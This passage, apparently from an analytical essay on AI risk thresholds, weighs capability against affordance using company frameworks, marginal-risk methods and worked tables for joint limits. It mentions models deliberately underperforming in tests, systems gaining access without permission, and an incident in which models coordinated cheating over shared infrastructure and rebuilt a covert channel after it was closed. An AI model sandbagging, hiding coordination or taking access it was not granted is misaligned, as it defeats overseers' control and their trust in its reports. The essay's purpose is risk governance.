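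OpenAI rates a model on the assumption that someone will equip it well. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "tracked categories" of capability, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. A High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways". Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026) reports that the company's protocol requires extra safeguards for models that can, with little or no human involvement, exploit new flaws and plan and execute novel cyberattacks.

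Taking tools away from such a model changes what it can do today but not its rating. OpenAI responds to the rating largely by limiting access. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A company can limit who uses a model by approving customers, limit what the model can use by running it on an isolated computer, or do both.

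OpenAI described the second kind of limit later that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, OpenAI cuts the model off from the live internet. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage it judges whether the protections together are enough for "the model's capabilities and access". So OpenAI uses a measure of capability to start the process, then decides what happens next by judging capability and affordance together.

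These rules are still changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August. The monitoring OpenAI had added by then had a computing overhead of about 20%.

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2026 it added "tracked" levels below those for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats the assessment of these levels separately from monitoring and from a trusted-access programme, much as OpenAI does. It also has a section on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. What a tester gives the model during elicitation affects the score, so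 even a "capability level" partly depends on affordance.

A tester who does this badly can confuse systems P and S in the first table, which have the same tools but capabilities of 10 and 20. If a test draws out only half of what S can do, S looks exactly like P and is judged to be within the joint limit. Google's report covers deliberate underperformance for this reason. A lower warning level also helps, since a warning at c × a = 10 would have flagged S even if the test showed only half its capability.

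### Measuring what the model adds

Musheno proposes that testers instead measure how much closer a model brings a particular person or group to a particular harm, compared with the tools they already have. He pictures the harm as a gate and the actor's money, skills, materials and contacts as rungs of a ladder. AI adds rungs, and the danger depends on who could almost reach the gate without it. Testers would compare novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without the model.

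Two studies that he cites show why the choice of harm matters as well. Non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants doing laboratory work, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed several stages. The models therefore added a lot when judged by the written plan, but little that the trial could detect when judged by the laboratory work, perhaps because knowledge wasn't what most people lacked.

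The method depends on the starting point. Suppose a group is at height 11 and the gate is at 20. Five companies each release a model that takes the group 2 steps further than the best earlier model.

| Release | Group's height | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 17 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 21 | 2 | 10 |

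Narayanan and Kapoor propose assessing "marginal risk" by comparing a new model with existing models as well as with other technology. "The tools an actor already possesses" would then include last month's model, so every company could truthfully report that its own model adds little, even if the additions together enable a group to do serious harm. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons avoids this problem by comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge a serious absolute risk even when its own addition is small.

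Musheno's own examples show another limitation of the ladder. Rungs on a ladder are interchangeable, but an explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't replace centrifuges. Someone who needs ten rungs of knowledge and ten of equipment will still fail with twenty of knowledge and no equipment. Testers therefore have to record which rungs are missing as well as how many.

### When a harm needs enough of both

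Now suppose a second harm requires both c and a to be at least 4, so a higher value of one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. We keep the four systems and add a fifth, T.

| System | c | a | c × a | Harmful now? | Limit of 20 on c × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 10 | No | Allowed |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 24 | Yes | Blocked |
| R | 2 | 12 | 24 | No | Blocked |
| S | 20 | 1 | 20 | No | Blocked |
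| T | 4 | 4 | 16 | Yes | Allowed |

The product limit now blocks R and S, which are harmless, and misses T. Changing its level can't fix this, because Q and R have the same product and only Q is harmful. A joint limit that blocks a system only if both c and a are at least 4 does work. Separate caps of 4 on c and a, either of which could block a system by itself, would block P, R and S unnecessarily.

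We could still express this rule as one number, the smaller of c and a. But no single index can rank R and T correctly for both harms, because R is more dangerous than T for the first and less dangerous for the second. The separability condition fails here again. A regulator worried about both harms therefore has to keep c and a separate and apply one rule for each harm.

A single joint limit is therefore reasonable for one harm, or for several in which capability replaces affordance at the same rate, if the people setting it know that rate well enough to choose the formula. If they know only that both inputs are necessary, they can set a separate limit on each and count a system as dangerous only when it exceeds both. This is safer than limiting the product of the two, provided both limits are low enough.

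Even two numbers, one for capability and one for affordance, are sometimes too few to set a danger limit. For example, two models could steal a hospital's records through different capabilities, one by breaking into computers and the other by deceiving staff over the phone.

| Could the model steal the records? | No tools | Network connection only | Phone line only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is good at hacking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
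| Model that is good at deception | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The network connection is the more dangerous tool for the first model, but the phone line is more dangerous for the second. We therefore can't rank either the tools or the models by danger without specifying the other. The rule in this case is the whole table, and a developer has to look up the combination of model and tool before granting access.

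Such tables grow quickly, since ten tools that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations for every model. Testers can skip most of them if an unused permission never reduces the most a system could do. Every subset of a safe set of permissions is then also safe, so they need to test only the largest sets that anyone plans to allow. This shortcut works for the most a system could do, but it may fail for test scores. Some of the crossed experiments found that an agent with many tools can perform worse when its harness handles them badly. A poor score with every tool on could then make a smaller, more dangerous set look safe.

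### Who can change each input, and who can undo it

A joint limit counts a very capable model with few tools and a weak model with many as equally dangerous if c × a is the same for both, but the same mistake can affect them very differently. Accidentally adding one unit of tools raises the product from 20 to 40 for S, at (20, 1), but only from 20 to 21 for a system at (1, 20). The marginal product of tools is c, so careless access matters most for capable models. For the system with many tools, a better model is the bigger risk, because going from c = 1 to c = 2 raises its product from 20 to 40 with no change to its permissions.

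The people who can make these changes are different too.

| Change | Who can make it | Roughly how fast | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | Its developer | Months | Yes, until someone publishes or steals the model |
| Adapt a published model | Anyone with a copy and some computing power | Days or weeks | No, other people have copies |
| Grant a password, tool or budget | The company that runs the model, or its customer | Minutes | They can withdraw it, but can't recover copied data or spent money |
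| Remove a content filter | Whoever runs the model | Minutes | Yes, if that person wants to |
| Gain access without permission | The system itself | Hours or days | Only after someone notices, and perhaps only in part |

The times are rough, but the differences between them affect how limits can be enforced. A review before each new model can keep up with training but not with customers who connect a new tool every day, so limits on affordances need automatic controls.

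Withdrawing access works only if the system can't get it back. In one account of the Hugging Face incident that Musheno cites, OpenAI's models used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating weeks before the attack. The company found out when this caused an outage, closed the holes and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their channel, which they later used in the attack. For models that can do this, the affordance term, a, in a danger limit has to include what they could reach as well as what their owners gave them.

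Responsibility is also harder to assign. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because that would settle who is liable, since the developer would answer for any failure. When a developer supplies c and a customer supplies a, neither may have known the product of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor its use and report misuse, since the host can see at least some of both c and a.

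A developer who publishes a model gives up this choice. P was harmless at (10, 1), and a joint limit would have allowed it. If its developer publishes P, the owner of R can download it and run it with R's existing tools. The result is (10, 12), and the product of 120 is six times the limit. Nobody has trained anything or bought a new tool, and the developer can't take the model back.
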